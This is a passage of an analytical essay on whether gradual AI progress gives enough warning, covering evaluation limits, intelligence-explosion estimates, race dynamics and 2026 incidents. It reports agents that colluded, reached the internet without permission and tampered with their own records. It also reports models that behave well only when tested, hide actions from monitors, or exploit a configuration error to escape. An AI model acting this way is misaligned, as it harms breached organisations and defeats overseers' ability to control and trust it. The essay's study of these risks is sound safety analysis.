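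Even moderate feedback would shorten the lead time, especially for people who expect a long warning. Suppose task length now doubles in four months, but each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last. If the danger begins at ten times the task length at which people recognise a warning, the lead time falls from 13 months to about 10. If it begins at a hundred times that length, the lead time falls from 27 months to about 15.

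## The objection that gradual progress may not give enough foresight

The argument that gradual progress leaves time to respond depends on four premises: AI improves in small steps, each step reveals faults that people can survive, people understand what those faults mean for more capable systems, and they put a remedy in place before the next dangerous step. If any of these is false, people can't count on having time to prevent a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow.

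### Sudden effects from steady improvement

A system's abilities can improve steadily while its effects on the world change suddenly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a system fails if it gets any of them wrong:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who watched only for completed tasks would see almost none until the system's success rate on each step passed 90%. The system would then go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding while that rate rose by only nine points. Many dangerous tasks, such as making a pathogen, have a lot of steps.

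A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) described another way gradual progress could fail to give enough foresight. If a system needs three abilities to match people, and developers achieve them one at a time, they will probably keep improving the first two while they work on the third. When the third reaches human level, the system will already be far better than people at the other two.

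The best reply is that developers can test for thresholds. In the example of the 50 steps, a tester who measured the success rate on each step could predict roughly when the system would start completing the whole task. Companies already set thresholds for some dangers. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI. The threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

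This works for dangers that someone has thought of and can measure, but even those are hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Nobody can be sure from a range that wide which side of the threshold the company is on.

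### Faults that tests don't reveal

Developers may also miss faults in a new system. In May 2026, METR said its estimates of task length were unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks it had then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) were also getting harder to measure.

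Some recent models can also recognise when they are being tested, which would let a system with the wrong goal behave well only during tests. Monitoring has gaps too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

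One reply is that everyday use reveals faults that tests miss, as it did with the hospital tool for predicting sepsis. The writer Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests make AI look more capable than it is. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

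These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace researchers, but a weaker reason to think AI is safe. Although an agent that fails at two-thirds of its long tasks would do an employee's job poorly, a thousand such agents trying to break into a computer system may need only one success.

### Warnings that people can argue about

Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known argument against expecting people to recognise a warning in time. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that started filling with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains that people don't want to look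 panicky, so they try to look calm while they watch the others, who are doing the same.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects many signs that AGI is near, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

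He points out that even leading experts have failed to foresee breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Most researchers know less than those on the leading project, so they are likely to be even more surprised.

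Yudkowsky also thinks researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. But companies pay researchers to do things that are barely possible, so the work will always feel hard. Tools also improve quickly. He estimated that a single graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

At one conference, a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that AI wouldn't reach 80% on a test of language understanding, where it then scored 50–60%. Within months, a new method reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that confident claims about distant dates weren't based on any real model of progress.

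Past milestones were also ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered the Go program AlphaGo a sign of more general progress, but he accepted that nobody could prove it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or wait for one, and that if they wait, "in the best case" they will act too late to help much.

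His examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but he doesn't count how often this happens, and he grants that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. Another commenter compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20, so someone can be surprised without having reasoned badly.

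Yudkowsky also misread some of his evidence. He attributed the gap between the ESPAI's dates for automating every task and every occupation to social pressure to give an acceptable answer. A commenter explained the gap better by pointing to the survey's questions about specific jobs.

The larger problem is that Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about recognising that AGI is near, while the argument from gradual progress depends on recognising faults in AI systems. People can agree that an AI system broke into a company and shouldn't do it again, even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. But they also need to agree on what the fault implies about more capable systems, and Yudkowsky's point is still strong on that question.

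One commenter noted that people react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so training might also help people respond to an ambiguous signal from AI. Another thought an accident on the scale of Chernobyl would change public attitudes immediately, but warned that a global catastrophe could happen without such an accident first.

### Progress that speeds up

Even a warning that everyone understands could come too late if progress accelerates. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on this possibility, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The researchers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, whose 2009 panel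 had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

They describe the same feedback between better models and faster research, and estimate how large an AI research workforce could be from the number of tokens (word fragments) that models generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

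More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent this with the formula

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>,

where *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, λ shows how much extra labour helps, and β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, they assume that labour grows in proportion to software quality. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

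They assume that software quality currently doubles in 4.5 months, and average earlier estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The table compares this with other values of *r*, keeping β the same.

| *r* | Change in length from one doubling to the next | First doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| 1 | None | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
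| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

With *r* at 1.39, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Taken literally, the formula would produce infinite progress after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down at such extremes and that *r* must eventually fall below 1.

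They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The estimates of *r* come from three areas of AI research, and in two of these the plausible range extends below 1. Computing power was also growing quickly in the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more hardware. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Some training runs take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much that would slow progress.

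Chan and colleagues conclude that there is "much uncertainty" but that the possibility deserves urgent attention. They say automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, and that AI might surpass people in a few areas long before it surpasses them in general, which would leave more time to respond.

Klainerman makes a different objection, arguing that great scientific advances come from new concepts and that nobody has explained how a system that optimises for a given objective would invent them. This may limit how far AI could go by itself. But compressing several years of ordinary improvements into one would still leave people much less time to respond.

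The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed about 80% of the company's recent speed-up to its use of AI in research. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

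Informed readers drew different conclusions from the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took it to mean that "we are running out of time". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but still thinks an explosion is "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. Even without an explosion, though, faster progress weakens the argument from gradual progress, because the lead time halves if the pace doubles and stays there.

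### Competition between companies and countries

People can understand a warning, have time to act, and still do nothing because they don't want to fall behind. A company that expects its rivals to continue may think it would lose the lead by stopping, without making anyone safer. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin says AI companies are "begging" for more time to test their systems, yet they continue to build them.

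Countries have the same problem. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

They also offer the best reply, which is that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could do more for safety without giving up its lead. Leaders who believed nobody could control such a system would also have little reason to build it first. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways for countries that don't trust each other to verify compliance with any agreement to slow down. They warn that a government could abuse its new powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

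### Harm without a clear warning

If people lose their influence gradually, no single event may give them a reason to resist while they still can.

Dependence on AI is already growing this way inside OpenAI. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. This dependence could grow without anyone deciding that the company should rely on agents. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research themselves could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems.

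The reply is that slow harm gives people more time to notice it, provided someone measures it. Governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer after researchers documented harm that had built up over decades. OpenAI publishes figures on how much its researchers rely on AI, and thinks the law should require all leading AI companies to do the same. But measurement helps only while the people losing influence still have enough to act on what they learn.

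### The events of 2026

The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether people respond to warnings from AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately on a test, but many of them worked together and got onto the internet without permission. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

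Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources into safety. That month Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction received more than 170 million views within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, while Trump refused to slow AI development.

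That same month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's secure environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

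The political response was slower. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported. Both bills were still in committee when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* described a renewed call for a pause after the November elections. An executive order also rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

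Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many voters were worried about the data centres themselves, so the poll doesn't measure how many people fear extinction. Members of both parties in the House then formed a group on AI safety, which plans to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

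These events can support the argument from gradual progress, as they roughly resemble how aviation became safer. The agents revealed a dangerous fault in an incident that people survived, and OpenAI stopped training, looked for similar weaknesses and fixed the ones it found. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much faster growth after July. Voters and legislators also started to pay attention.

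They can also support the objection. OpenAI hadn't foreseen the breach, and its August measures didn't prevent another escape in September. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the two famous incidents were part of a larger problem. When it resumed training, nobody had legally required it to show that its systems were safe. METR and Redwood hadn't verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

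Each reading is partly right. The September escape was much smaller than the July breach and OpenAI contained it, which suggests the company had learned something. But every pause was voluntary and short, and the companies largely decided for themselves when it was safe to continue.

Congress may not soon be able to change that. Trump could veto any law, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking as those of 2026 to change Trump's mind or win that many Republican votes. If he is right, strong regulation depends on another serious warning that people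 survive.

### The weakest premises

The weakest premise is that people can put a remedy in place before the next dangerous step. Faster progress and competition both make this harder, and in 2026 the remedies were partial even though the warning was unusually clear. By the end of November, Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced AI. By then, at the fastest rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can do would have doubled about one and a half times since the July breach.

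The premise that people understand what a fault implies is also weak. Hardly anyone denied that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Amodei concluded that the industry should slow down, while Trump concluded that it shouldn't. The other two premises have held up better. AI has mostly improved in steps that people could measure, though AI that automates its own development could change that. The faults that came to light in 2026 were survivable, but that is weak evidence about systems that are better at hiding what they do.
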